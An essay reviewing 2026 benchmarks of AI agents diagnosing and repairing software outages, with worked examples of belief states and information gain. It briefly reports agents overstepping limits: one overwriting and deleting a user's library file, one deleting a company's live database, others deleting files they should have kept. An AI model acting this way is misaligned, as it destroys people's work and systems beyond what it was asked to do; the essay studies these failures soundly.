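The models in these tests date from early 2026, and agents have improved since. In October 2026 Cognition released an incident-response agent, Devin Oncall. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that it diagnosed and mitigated every failure in SREGym-Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. They also agree with much of the earlier criticism, writing that until the past year agents were worse at investigating than at coding, were too quick to declare an answer, and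 did not search widely enough.

A perfect score on a small set leaves some room for doubt. An agent that fails 13 percent of all such problems would still have about a 5 percent chance of solving 21 random ones in a row. The larger uncertainty is how well any fixed set of injected faults represents the failures that nobody thought to inject. In Traversal's *ORCA-Bench*, which has 1,079 incidents in a system of 19 services, even the best models named the right cause only 25 percent of the time and gave an implausible cause in up to 40 percent of incidents. The two results don't contradict each other, because the agents and the grading differ, but ORCA-Bench makes it hard to treat diagnosis as solved.

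*Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind SREGym, shows how much easier diagnosis is with a closed list of answers. Its pipeline contains no language-model agent. An ordinary program collects evidence from the cluster and turns it into a set of possible causes, and a system called Jev, which can only choose among options, picks the most likely one. On 21 faults from SREGym-Lite, the pipeline passed 80 of 105 diagnoses, with a median time of 14.6 seconds. Most of these faults need no open-ended investigation once the right answer is among the options. As with the solder, the weakness is that Jev cannot choose a cause that the collecting program never offered.

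### Construction has endless possibilities too

One objection is that builders also face an endless space. Agents write checkouts for web shops even though the number of possible checkout programs is unlimited.

Construction and diagnosis differ in how many of the possible answers are acceptable. Suppose an agent tries candidates at random, without repeating any. If 100 of 1,000 possible programs satisfy the description, it finds one after about 10 tries on average. If only one of 1,000 possible faults is the real one, it needs about 500. Doubling the number of programs, good and bad alike, barely changes the length of the builder's search, but doubling the number of possible faults doubles the search for the real one. No sensible agent searches at random, but any search method benefits from having many acceptable answers. The circuit's designer could have produced the number 12 with multipliers,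 repeated addition or a stored table, but when the circuit outputs 10, only one explanation of the error is correct.

On ITBench-AA, an incident-diagnosis benchmark, an agent loses credit if it names the right cause but adds other things that were going wrong, as Hugging Face explains. Extra investigation only helps if the agent uses it to discard wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per incident and scored 30 percent, while a smaller model averaged 58 turns and scored 37 percent.

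But the contrast is much weaker for mitigation, because many different actions can restore service. Rolling back the shop's software works against any bug in the new release. In SREGym, agents often restored service even after a wrong diagnosis. Without disturbances, Claude Code succeeded in 84 percent of runs with a right diagnosis and 54 percent of runs with a wrong one, and Codex in 76 and 35 percent. Across all pairings and conditions, mitigation succeeded after 68 to 89 percent of right diagnoses. Clark and colleagues saw two ways an agent could succeed after a wrong diagnosis. It might recognize a symptom and apply the usual remedy, such as a restart, which sometimes works even if the agent doesn't understand the cause. Or it might notice that the failure persisted and reconsider. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one.

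A correct diagnosis probably helps less than the gap between those rates suggests, because some failures are easy both to explain and to fix. An agent that is wrong about the cause often still has a fair chance of getting the service running again.

Diagnosis does not always have to identify the exact fault, either. If M1 and A1 are on the same replaceable board, a technician can replace the board without learning which one was broken.

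Construction can be less forgiving than the objection and the reply both assume. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), models have trouble working out what users want, respecting unstated constraints, and foreseeing the long-term effects of their changes. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent on this benchmark, where maintainers' standards determine what is acceptable. Each unstated constraint rules out some programs, and the builder doesn't know which ones. The builder, too, is therefore searching for something nobody has written down. But the builder still has the advantage of being able to ask people about their unstated requirements, and those people would often accept more than one solution.

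### Can broad training fill in the list?

Language models may not need a complete list of possible faults if they can guess well. Reiter distinguished two kinds of diagnosis. Diagnosis from first principles uses only the system's design and the observations, while diagnosis by experience uses rules of thumb such as "when this symptom appears, that part is to blame in 90 percent of cases". At the time, programmers had to extract these rules from human experts one by one. A language model is trained on a vast number of manuals, bug reports and accounts of past outages, so it starts with a lot of this knowledge, including knowledge of faults that no engineer on the team has seen.

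For familiar kinds of fault, the evidence supports this reply. Agents did about as well when Clark and colleagues moved known faults to new applications, and further practice makes them faster. In *Exo* (2026), an agent that can rewrite its own tools worked through 21 SREGym incidents with feedback, then diagnosed 20 new ones from the same fault families in other applications. Its median time was 53 seconds, against 81 for a version that could not rewrite its tools, and accuracy was about the same. During the first 21 incidents, the agent had built a tool that collects the usual evidence in a single step, and it started with that tool on the new ones. Datadog, a monitoring company, trained a smaller model, Scout 1.0, on simulated incidents with known causes. The company says the model is competitive with the leading ones on SREGym, according to *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue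 checks* (Sugue, 2026).

None of this tests unfamiliar failures, where experience may help less. The same agent in *Exo* also played an online game. On repetitive goals, such as training a character to fight, it cost less than two rival agents. On quests, where each task needs different steps, it cost more than both because it spent effort on tools it could seldom reuse.

The disk problem challenges the reply more directly. Read errors are among the best-known signs of a failing disk, and the models' training data almost certainly included many examples. Yet the models never applied this knowledge, perhaps because so many failures in Kubernetes clusters come from software and its settings. Knowing which faults are common helps an agent decide where to look first, but it does harm when the agent stops looking as soon as it finds a possible cause of a common kind. For example, the agents kept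 blaming low memory limits, but some of those limits had been in place while the service was healthy, so they do little by themselves to explain why it later failed.

In another SREGym problem, somebody has changed a database's password, so a program that depends on the database can't log in and crashes. The agents saw that the program could reach the database over the network but that its login then failed, which points to the password rather than a lack of memory. In one run, the agent several times named the command that sets the password as a possible cause, but still concluded that the program had run out of memory.

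## Acting on a system whose state is unknown

Even if the agent correctly traces the checkout failure to the new release, it may not know whether the release changed the database layout, which other programs read that database, or whether an engineer has already started a rollback by hand. Any of these could make the obvious fix the wrong one.

### Belief states

Planning theory has a standard way to describe an agent in this position. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, consider an agent that never sees the true state of its world, only observations that may be incomplete or misleading. The agent keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each state the world might be in. After every action it works out how the world may have changed, then raises the probability of the states that best fit the new observation:

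b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a turns state s into s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the chance of then observing o. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b) makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the agent at the checkout searches the database's log for a "disk full" message and finds none. This is weaker evidence against a full disk than it looks, because a database with a full disk may be unable to write to its log. If the message would be missing half the time when the disk is full, and always missing otherwise, the probability of a full disk falls from 20 to 11 percent. The probability that the deployment is the cause rises from 50 to 56 percent, the network from 20 to 22 percent, and an unlisted cause from 10 to 11 percent.

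Knowing only the most likely state isn't enough to choose the best action. Kaelbling and colleagues show this with a puzzle about two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the reward door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives the correct side 85 percent of the time. If an agent has one action left and is 80 percent sure where the tiger is, opening the other door would lose 12 points on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100). It should listen unless it is at least 90 percent sure. At 95 percent it should open the other door, even though the most likely state is the same as at 80 percent.

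A correctly computed belief state also contains everything useful in the agent's history, so the agent could discard its logs. But computing it requires a complete list of the system's possible states and a correct model of how the system moves between them, and nobody has either for a failing web shop.

Language-model agents, by contrast, usually keep the whole history as a growing text and choose each action from it (*PABU*, 2026). The text contains the evidence, but the model may not weigh it consistently. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) point out that two histories supporting exactly the same beliefs can lead a model to different actions because the wording or order differs. They attribute agents' tendency to commit too early on ambiguous evidence to the lack of an explicit belief. Memory can make this worse. According to *Belief Memory* (2026), existing memory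 systems store conclusions from partial evidence as settled facts, so "probably not the disk" is saved as "not the disk".

Chattopadhayay and Halder's remedy is a separate program that computes the probabilities and shows the model only those. It improved results on the tiger puzzle and on a simulated network attack. Both are small problems for which the researchers could give the program a full model of the world, so the results are weak evidence that the remedy would help with outages.

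### Four things an agent may not know

Diagnosis tries to find out what is broken now, and more than one thing may be broken. If the shop had both a bad release and a full disk, undoing the release would not clear the error page.

An agent may also not know what was changed or who changed it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked only to run one function in a text-summarizing library. The agent overwrote one of the library's source files with placeholder content, ran the function, and then deleted the file while cleaning up. It seems to have treated somebody else's file as its own scratch work. Because of this kind of mistake, OpenAI tests whether its coding models preserve users' work.

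Inspecting one part of a system often doesn't show what else depends on it. In another of Do and colleagues' examples, an agent had to move a function from one file to another. It read those two files but none of the three others that the move affected.

Finally, an agent may not know which environment it is in. Companies often keep a test copy of a system beside the live one, with the same names and similar data, and a command that is harmless in the test copy can do serious damage in the live one. In 2026, an agent at the startup PocketOS deleted the company's live database after assuming that its command would affect only the test environment.

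These uncertainties compound. If its mistakes are independent, an agent that is 90 percent sure of each of the four answers is right about all four only 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴).

### SRE-Marathon: sixty faults in an hour

Most incident benchmarks reduce this uncertainty by starting from a healthy system, injecting one problem and telling the agent that there is an incident. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead puts an agent in charge of a live application for a nominal 90 minutes. The agent is not told when a fault begins, and about sixty arrive during the first hour, at a rate that increases fourfold. On average about six are active at once, with a peak of 10 or 11.

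The faults come from a catalog of 700 across three applications, in proportions taken from a study of serious incidents at a large cloud service. Many arrive as ordinary-looking updates that have passed the usual automatic tests. In one, the code reads a setting under a new name while the system still supplies it under the old one. The agent gets a list of alerts generated by 44 fixed rules and has to work out which belong together. In the three applications, 39, 47 and 76 percent of alerts fit more than one active fault.

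Every two minutes, the benchmark starts the agent afresh with the full alert history and whatever notes it saved earlier. The agent then has 110 seconds to investigate and act. It can restart programs, roll them back, change settings or write and deploy a code fix. The score follows each fault through three stages:

Score = 100 · (1 − d/2) · (1/|F|) · Σ (a + ab + abc)/3

The sum is over all faults in the set F. For each fault, a is 1 if the agent linked at least one of the fault's alerts to a matching incident, b is 1 if the agent named exactly the right service and the faulty component or setting, and c is 1 if the agent repaired the fault while it was active. Each is otherwise 0. If the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole test system, d is 1 and the score halves, but no agent attempted one.

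An agent can score quite well without repairing anything. If it grouped the alerts for every fault correctly and did nothing else, it would get 33.3. Tian and colleagues tested ten methods, nine of which used a language model, either Kimi K2.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna. These are some of the results:

| Method | Model | Alerts linked (%) | Fault located (%) | Fault repaired (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
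| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5 | 49.1 | 1.7 | 41.3 |
| Runbook | none | 65.8 | 36.4 | 2.4 | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6 | 31.3 | 1.7 | 31.3 |
| ORBIT | Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| RAG | Kimi K2.5 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2 | 13.8 | 2.3 | 20.4 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 14.3 |

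Runbook is a fixed table that maps each kind of alert to one action, such as a rollback for errors or a restart for a crashed program. It beat every agent except Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5, and no method repaired more than its 2.4 percent of faults. Only Keep-agent took any faults through all three stages, one of 57 in one run and two of 59 in another.

The most useful comparison for the question of unknown state is between Keep-agent and RAG. Both make one model call per turn, with the same instructions and the same way of collecting evidence. In RAG the model groups the alerts itself, while in Keep-agent an ordinary program groups most of them by the component they mention and keeps that record from turn to turn. Keep-agent scored 41.3 to RAG's 23.5 with Kimi K2.5, and 31.3 to 8.2 with GPT-5.6 Luna. These results suggest that agents benefit when something outside the model keeps track of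 the situation, although Keep-agent's record contains no probabilities and so isn't a belief state in the strict sense.

Agents that acted usually chose the right service but the wrong remedy. Claude Code, for example, identified a service that was failing because of a bad release, then tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It reached the correct rollback two minutes before the benchmark withdrew the fault, too late for the rollback to work.

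Withdrawing each fault after only 4 to 12 minutes seriously limits what can be concluded from the repair figures. For the methods that repaired anything, the median repair took between 7 and 13 minutes, so many faults probably disappeared before an agent had a fair chance to fix them. Tian and colleagues also gave ReAct shorter runs in which faults stayed until the end. It repaired 50 percent of the faults in runs with five and 18 percent in runs with ten. The shorter runs differed in other ways as well, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra time and how much from having fewer faults.

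The models were also fairly cheap, with a budget of less than $8 per run, and Tian and colleagues say that neither is the most capable available. A diagnosis that names the right cause in unexpected words scores zero. The scores also depend heavily on which faults come up. ReAct scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 on three fault schedules for the same application. All ten methods faced the same schedule, but a gap of a few points between two of them is weak evidence that one is better.

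Tian and colleagues also measured how many user requests failed or were slow, compared with a run in which nobody intervened. Four methods using Kimi K2.5 appeared to do 24 to 50 percent worse than no intervention. But one of the four took only five actions in three runs, and ORBIT did 7 percent better than no intervention despite taking no actions, so some of these differences must be noise.

### SWE-MISBEHAVIOR: acting before reading

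An agent under less time pressure could check the system's state before acting. Do and colleagues tested whether coding agents check first on routine jobs: writing a missing function, moving or deleting files, and running or testing existing code. Their benchmark has about 7,400 such tasks from 115 real projects, and each agent attempted a sample of them.

Eleven checks define the boundary. Some concern changes that nobody requested, such as rewriting existing text, creating, editing or deleting other files, or installing software. An agent fails another check if it doesn't read the files the task depends on. The rest cover problems such as broken syntax, wasted computing and not doing the task. This definition is broad, and a syntax error is an odd thing to count as a boundary violation, so the individual checks are more informative than the average.

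Agents failed the reading check more often than any other. In the writing tasks, they failed it 22 to 33 percent of the time on average. In the detailed results for smolagents and OpenHands, two of the four agent programs, the failure rate was zero when everything relevant was in one file and 65 to 100 percent when the function relied on other files. When the task was to run or test code, the rate reached 98.5 percent for one combination of agent and model. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 did better on most checks but still failed this one in 73.5 percent of those tasks.

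From these results and the agents' logs, Do and colleagues conclude that agents tend to act before they have looked at what their work depends on. The percentages alone don't establish this, because the check also fails a cautious agent that reads even one file more than required.

An agent can also read the relevant files and still misjudge which ones belong. One task asked agents to find and delete a misplaced file whose imports (its references to other code) no longer worked. GPT-5 in smolagents passed the check that it had read the files in 49 of 50 cases, but in 46 of the 50 it deleted something it should have kept.

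Do and colleagues then tried to reduce the violations, using Gemini 2.5 Flash in two agent programs. They wrote rules for the agent, such as "inspect relevant files before changing anything", and built five tools. One tool lists every file that uses a given function, and another replaces the body of one function without touching the rest of the file. In their full method, CODE-KIT, a second model picks only the rules and tools that suit each task.

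| Method | Average violations, smolagents / OpenHands (%) | Failed reading check, smolagents / OpenHands (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12.8 / 18.2 | 52.2 / 59.9 |
| Rules only | 13.0 / 17.0 | 39.3 / 56.1 |
| Tools only | 10.5 / 15.8 | 43.7 / 56.7 |
| CODE-KIT | 6.1 / 12.3 | 20.7 / 43.5 |

Telling the agents to be careful barely changed average violations. In smolagents, the instruction improved reading, but the share of tasks the agent failed to complete rose from 32 to 44 percent. CODE-KIT cut average violations by 52 percent in smolagents and 32 percent in OpenHands, and both completed more tasks. It helps partly because a tool that lists a function's users shows the agent part of the system's state that it would otherwise have to think to look for. However, the tool that traces a file's own dependencies goes only one step deep, and agents in OpenHands could still bypass the special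 tools through the command line.

The models in these tests date from 2025, so current agents may well be more careful. The tasks also aren't repairs, and several are clearly construction, so the results cast some doubt on the idea that unknown state is a problem specific to repair.

### Builders in old code

The objection is that anyone who builds inside an existing system faces the same ignorance. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) provides good evidence for this. It describes an agent that moved old business software to a new system. The agent carried over the rules that the code stated openly but missed several implicit ones. One of these prevented users from deleting certain codes, some of which came from a value that the program loads from its database at startup. The old source code shows that this value exists, but the value itself is available only in the running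 system.

On *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), agents generally scored lower on tasks that adapt an existing codebase than on tasks that start from scratch, although the tasks differ in other ways too. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) found that agents succeed less often when they continue from their own earlier changes than when they start from the developers' version. This was mainly because the earlier changes had left tests failing, rather than because the code had become harder to work with. When agents succeeded from both starting points, they used only about 3 percent more text on their own code.

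*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison of repair and construction. The researchers looked for breaking changes, meaning edits that could stop other code from working, in thousands of contributions by agents to public Python projects. They found one in 2.69 percent of the files agents edited to fix bugs and 2.89 percent of those edited to add features, which is practically no difference. The rate was 6.72 percent for refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does, and 9.35 percent for routine chores. Refactoring often involves renaming and moving things that other code uses, so some of its higher rate is inherent to the work. Even so, the figures suggest that the risk depends more on how much existing structure an agent changes than on whether it is repairing anything.

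So the objection holds for three of the four kinds of ignorance. A builder in an old codebase may not know who changed what, what depends on the code, or which environment a command will reach. Not knowing what is broken now is mainly a problem for repair, though a builder may also inherit failing tests.

But a builder can usually remove much more of this ignorance before acting. In a private copy of a codebase, a file that the agent read an hour ago still has the same contents, so the agent can keep reading until it is nearly certain. While it is only reading, it can skip the step in the belief-state formula that accounts for how the world may have changed. Chattopadhayay and Halder mention that an earlier version of their algorithm accidentally omitted that step, which gives wrong probabilities whenever the world changes between observations. A live system changes constantly, even when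 the agent does nothing. If the agent at the checkout finds free space on the disk at 14:10, customers' orders and the growing error log may have filled it by 14:20.

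## Choosing what to check next

The agent at the failed checkout can't check everything before the situation changes again. Each check takes time, and some are much more informative than others, so the order matters. Information theory offers a way to choose that order and a standard for judging how well agents investigate.

### What a check is worth

Entropy measures uncertainty about which of several possibilities is true. For probabilities p₁, …, pₙ it is

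H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Uncertainty is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In the web shop, the deployment has a probability of 0.5 and contributes 0.500 bits. The disk and the network, at 0.2 each, contribute 0.464 bits each, and the unlisted cause, at 0.1, contributes 0.332 bits. The total is 1.76 bits, assuming that exactly one of the four is the cause.

The expected information gain of a check is the entropy beforehand minus the average entropy afterwards, weighting each possible result r by its probability:

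Gain = H − Σᵣ Pr(r) · H(after r)

Suppose a check shows for certain whether the deployment is to blame. Half the time the answer is yes, and no uncertainty remains. The other half, the remaining candidates have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which leaves 1.52 bits of entropy. The average is 0.76 bits, down from 1.76 before the check, so the check removes 1 bit. A check that shows for certain whether the disk is to blame removes only 0.72 bits on average, because the answer will probably be no. If every check took equally long, the agent should start with the deployment. De Kleer and Williams chose circuit measurements the same way, taking whichever would leave the least entropy on average.

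But checks don't take equally long. To test the deployment, the agent might have to set up a private copy of the shop and send a failed order through the old and new versions. Looking up free disk space takes one command. With some illustrative times, the order changes:

| Check | Gain (bits) | Time (minutes) | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a failed order through both versions in a private copy | 1.00 | 10 | 0.10 |
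| Look up the free space on the database's disk | 0.72 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Test the connection between the shop and the database | 0.72 | 2 | 0.36 |
| Search the database's log for a "disk full" message | 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 |

The agent should now check the disk first, then the network, and finally the deployment, even though the deployment is the most likely cause. If the agent stops as soon as it finds the cause, this order takes 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 11.1 minutes if it starts with the deployment. Rolling back the live shop would also test the deployment, perhaps faster, but the agent would have to weigh any harm the rollback does as well as the time it takes.

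The last row is the log search from the discussion of belief states, where a full disk leaves no message half the time. It tests the same candidate as the free-space command and takes just as long, but is worth only slightly more than a third as much.

### When the cause is not on the list

The calculation treats "something not on the list" as a single candidate, although it covers more than one possible cause. If that row stands for 1,000 equally likely causes, the uncertainty at the start is 2.76 bits rather than 1.76. The true figure is unknown because nobody knows how many causes belong in that row.

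The problem gets worse as the investigation proceeds. Once the agent has ruled out the three named causes, all of the probability is on the last row, so the entropy is zero. By this measure the diagnosis is complete, but the agent still doesn't know what is wrong.

The formula also assigns no value to checks that could add a candidate to the list. Reading the payment company's announcements would reveal the change it made at 14:09. But if the agent expects the same announcements under the three named causes and the vague fourth one, the expected gain is zero and it never looks. An observation that none of the named causes would explain should raise the probability of the fourth, but only if the agent has some estimate of how often unlisted causes produce such observations. The agent therefore needs to spend some time on broad checks that the calculation can't justify.

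### How agents actually investigate

A typical agent doesn't calculate the expected information gain of each check. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a benchmark for diagnosing cloud systems, lists choosing checks this way as a topic for future research. An agent might still approximate good choices without doing the arithmetic, as experienced engineers do, but the evidence is that agents often don't.

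The most common mistake is stopping too soon. The agents in SREGym did this when they took the first plausible anomaly for the fault. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues counted how often it happens on another benchmark, OpenRCA. OpenRCA has 335 incidents from a telecom company, a bank and an online market, with more than 68 gigabytes of logs, performance figures and request records. A fully correct answer gives the faulty component, the time and the reason. Kim and colleagues ran five models, most of them from 2025, on every incident, and between 3.9 and 12.5 percent of the answers were fully correct.

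In 39.9 percent of the 1,675 runs, the agent treated the first anomaly it found as the root cause. In 63.9 percent it skipped a relevant component or measurement, for example by studying processor load and never looking at the network. In 18.6 percent it accepted a finding without checking it against another source. The most common problem, in 71.2 percent of runs, was that the agent misread data it had already retrieved. The theory above doesn't account for this problem because it assumes that whoever makes a check understands the result.

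Instructions to investigate more carefully did little to improve Claude Sonnet 4's diagnoses. Kim and colleagues gave it a template that required a hypothesis for each kind of measurement, and separately tried warning it about the common mistakes. The template made the agent search more widely, and the warnings appeared in its reasoning, but neither made it meaningfully better at finding causes on 70 bank incidents. Kim and colleagues blame the agent program that all five models shared. That is possible, but they didn't run the same models in a different program, and models of the same generation could share the same weaknesses.

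Some of the failures may also be due to flaws in OpenRCA. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* argues that the evidence in some incidents is too incomplete or ambiguous to single out the labeled answer. Traversal has an interest in this argument because it sells a diagnosis product and has its own benchmark, but if it's right, some of the answers marked wrong were reasonable. Newer models also score higher, and LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9 percent.

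Agents also keep believing an explanation after evidence contradicts it. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) studied this in a simplified setting, where the model received ready-made alerts and a map of the system and only had to reason about a single fault. They tested six open models and had GPT-5 label the reasoning errors in 3,073 transcripts. Four errors were each associated with at least a 45 percent lower chance of a correct answer: settling on one hypothesis early, failing to revise a claim that later evidence contradicted, picking evidence arbitrarily, and repeating steps without progress. Hard incidents may explain some of that gap, since they could cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer.

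Riddell and colleagues also found that their models usually did better without alerts about individual requests. An ideal reasoner would not do worse on average with extra evidence that takes no resources to gather, because expected information gain is never negative. When given the alerts, the models focused on which service called which and missed other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. These models were fairly small, the largest with 104 billion parameters, and stronger ones may handle the extra evidence better.

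Mistaking correlation for cause is a related error. Suppose the web shop's payment button doesn't work, so customers press it repeatedly. The extra traffic increases the load on the servers' processors. If an agent checks processor load first, it finds a real anomaly that began around the time of the failure, but the failure caused the load.

Wang and colleagues saw several mistakes of this kind. In a ticket-booking application, a broken shared database produced errors in the logs of the services that used it, and agents blamed those services. Agents also treated missing logs as an absence of evidence, although they can be a clue that a component has crashed. Some agents created false evidence by testing a connection on the wrong port and counting the resulting error as a symptom of the outage.

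### ITBench-AA: finding the cause and nothing else

ITBench-AA penalizes agents both for missing causes and for naming false ones. IBM and the testing company Artificial Analysis launched it in May 2026 with 59 incidents, 19 of them private. Each incident is a saved snapshot of a Kubernetes system, which the agent explores with shell commands for up to 100 turns. In one, customers get errors from a shop's front end because a network rule blocks all of the front end's ports.

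An agent scores zero on an attempt if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of the components it named that were causes. If every failure had one cause, an agent that always named it along with one component that wasn't a cause would score 50 percent, so a score of about 50 percent doesn't necessarily mean that the agent missed half the causes.

The strictness of this rule is debatable. Artificial Analysis and IBM report that some agents lost points for naming the program that the benchmark's designers had used to inject the fault. In a sense, those agents had traced the outage further back than the official answer does, and their scores depended on how far back the designers thought a diagnosis should go.

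When ITBench-AA launched, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46 and Qwen3.7 Max with 42. By late November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2 percent, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5. The best score rose by about nine points in six months, while the best score on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests bug fixing from a written report, rose by at least 35 points in nine months. The two scales aren't comparable, but the slower rise on ITBench-AA fits the idea that finding an undescribed fault is the harder part of the work.

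GPT-6 Astra took the fewest turns, averaging 12.9, compared with 31 for GPT-5.5 at launch. It isn't among the top three. It may be stopping early, or it may work efficiently and lose points elsewhere.

### Right answers with missing evidence

Wang and colleagues designed Cloud-OpsBench to measure whether an agent had good reason for its final answer, which the answer alone doesn't show. They injected 57 types of fault into two applications, an online shop with 11 services and the ticket-booking system with 41, and recorded what 12 diagnostic tools returned in each of 754 cases. Agents can use the tools in any order, and they all work from the same recorded evidence.

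For each case, reviewers wrote down the facts that a complete diagnosis has to establish, three on average. In one case, a currency service sends traffic only to programs that have two particular labels, but the programs have only one. The agent has to observe that no programs are receiving traffic, which labels the service requires, and which the programs have. It can get the last two facts separately or from a single configuration file, and the benchmark accepts either.

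On average, the eleven models named the right component and type of fault in 59 percent of the shop's cases and 49 percent of the ticket system's. The best scores were 78 percent for the shop, from GLM-5.1, and 68 percent for the ticket system, from GPT-5. GPT-5 was right in 68 percent of cases in both applications, but it gave almost half of those diagnoses without the full evidence for them (33.1 percent of all the shop's cases and 29.4 percent of the ticket system's).

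The reviewers might have missed other valid routes to the answer, so Wang and colleagues examined 100 of these incomplete investigations by three of the models. In only 5 percent had the agent used a valid route that the reviewers overlooked. In 73 percent, it had found a relevant error message and stopped without tracing its source. In the other 22 percent, it had guessed from evidence that was still consistent with several faults.

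Stopping at a telling error message may be reasonable. An agent that is 95 percent sure of the cause can gain at most 0.29 bits of information from a yes-or-no check on it, so it may do better to act on its diagnosis. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such messages often point strongly to the right type of fault. They also gave the agents a list of permitted components and fault types, which made it easier to guess well than in a real outage. Even the best models did far worse on ORCA-Bench than in Wang and colleagues' tests.

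Missing evidence matters more when somebody has to repair the fault. In one case, an agent correctly reported that a login service was using the wrong port for its database. It had seen that port 34001 refused connections, but it never looked up the port the database used, 3306, which was needed for the fix. In another case, an agent correctly blamed the code for a slow product catalog, whose response time had risen from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. It never opened the code, where it would have found an instruction to wait three seconds.

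An agent can also collect all the required evidence and still give a wrong diagnosis, as Qwen3-14B did in 21.7 percent of the shop's cases. Longer investigations didn't reliably help. Qwen3-8B averaged almost 16 steps on the shop, but 45 percent of its tool calls exactly repeated earlier ones.

How much evidence a model gathers depends heavily on the program around it. In the ticket system, GLM-5.1 collected complete evidence in 38 percent of cases when it ran in a simple loop and 81 percent when it ran in the coding agent Codex. Correct diagnoses rose much less, from 55 to 67 percent, and Codex used about 60 percent more text than the simple loop. *EviRCA* (2026) gives the surrounding program an even larger role. An ordinary program extracts the evidence and the model does only the final reasoning, because letting a model explore raw data freely proved expensive and unstable.

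*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the successor to OpenRCA, measures the same gap using faults that the researchers injected themselves, so they could work forwards from each fault and verify the chain of effects that led to the symptoms. Across 500 cases and 11 models, agents named at least one faulty service in 76.0 percent of cases, connected it to the symptoms by a verified chain in 61.5 percent, and named the exact set of causes in 20.7 percent. Incomplete or overlong lists of causes were therefore a bigger problem here than naming a faulty service without correctly connecting it to the symptoms.

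Coding agents also sometimes succeed by luck. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study called AgentLens, which found that, depending on the model, 0.5 to 23.2 percent of the bug fixes that passed their tests came from chaotic or unverified work. Those fixes had at least passed a test, but a lucky diagnosis is untested until somebody acts on it.

### Do better instruments help?

If agents investigate badly because their checks reveal too little, better tools should help. Programmers have long used debuggers, which pause a running program and show its current values. In early 2025, coding agents usually had only error messages to work from. They changed the code, ran it again and read the next message.

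*debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes an environment built at Microsoft that gave agents Python's standard debugger. In the paper's example, a script crashes because it looks up a column called "Price" in a table of Titanic passengers. The agent pauses the script at the line that fails, prints the column names and sees that the column is called "prix". This single check finds the name, which the agent would otherwise have had to guess by repeatedly rewriting the script.

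Yuan and colleagues compared three versions of a simple agent, each with up to 50 steps and 10 rewrites. One had no debugger, one had it from the start, and one got it only after five rewrites. In *debug-gym*, a blog post about the work, Willison (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 37.2 percent of 300 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite without the debugger, 48.4 percent with it from the start, and 52.1 percent with it after five rewrites. The small advantage of getting the debugger late over having it from the start makes sense if a rewrite is a quick check that settles the easy bugs. That only works in a private copy, where a failed rewrite does no damage.

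The debugger didn't help every model, and it lowered the repair rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Microsoft's *Debug-gym* announcement suggests that training data at the time contained few examples of people working through a bug step by step. How an agent uses the debugger also matters. In a later experiment with another system, InspectCoder, the agent's success rate was 67.9 percent when it used the debugger through a program that kept track of the session, and 25.7 percent when it used the debugger directly. *Debug2Fix* gave the debugger to a separate helper agent and improved some models' results by more than 20 percent.

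Current models hardly need a debugger on short programs. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted 610 one-line faults in solutions to programming puzzles and asked three models to find them. The models found at least 98.2 percent of the faults from the code and the puzzle's description alone, and between 96.7 and 99.9 percent after the researchers rewrote the programs to make them confusing. Encouraging the models to use the debugger and run the program added at most 2.1 percentage points and used 15 to 27 times as much text, because the extra checks had almost no uncertainty left to remove. But these programs were typically under 20 lines before the rewriting, each came with a full description of what it should do, and the models knew that exactly one line was wrong.

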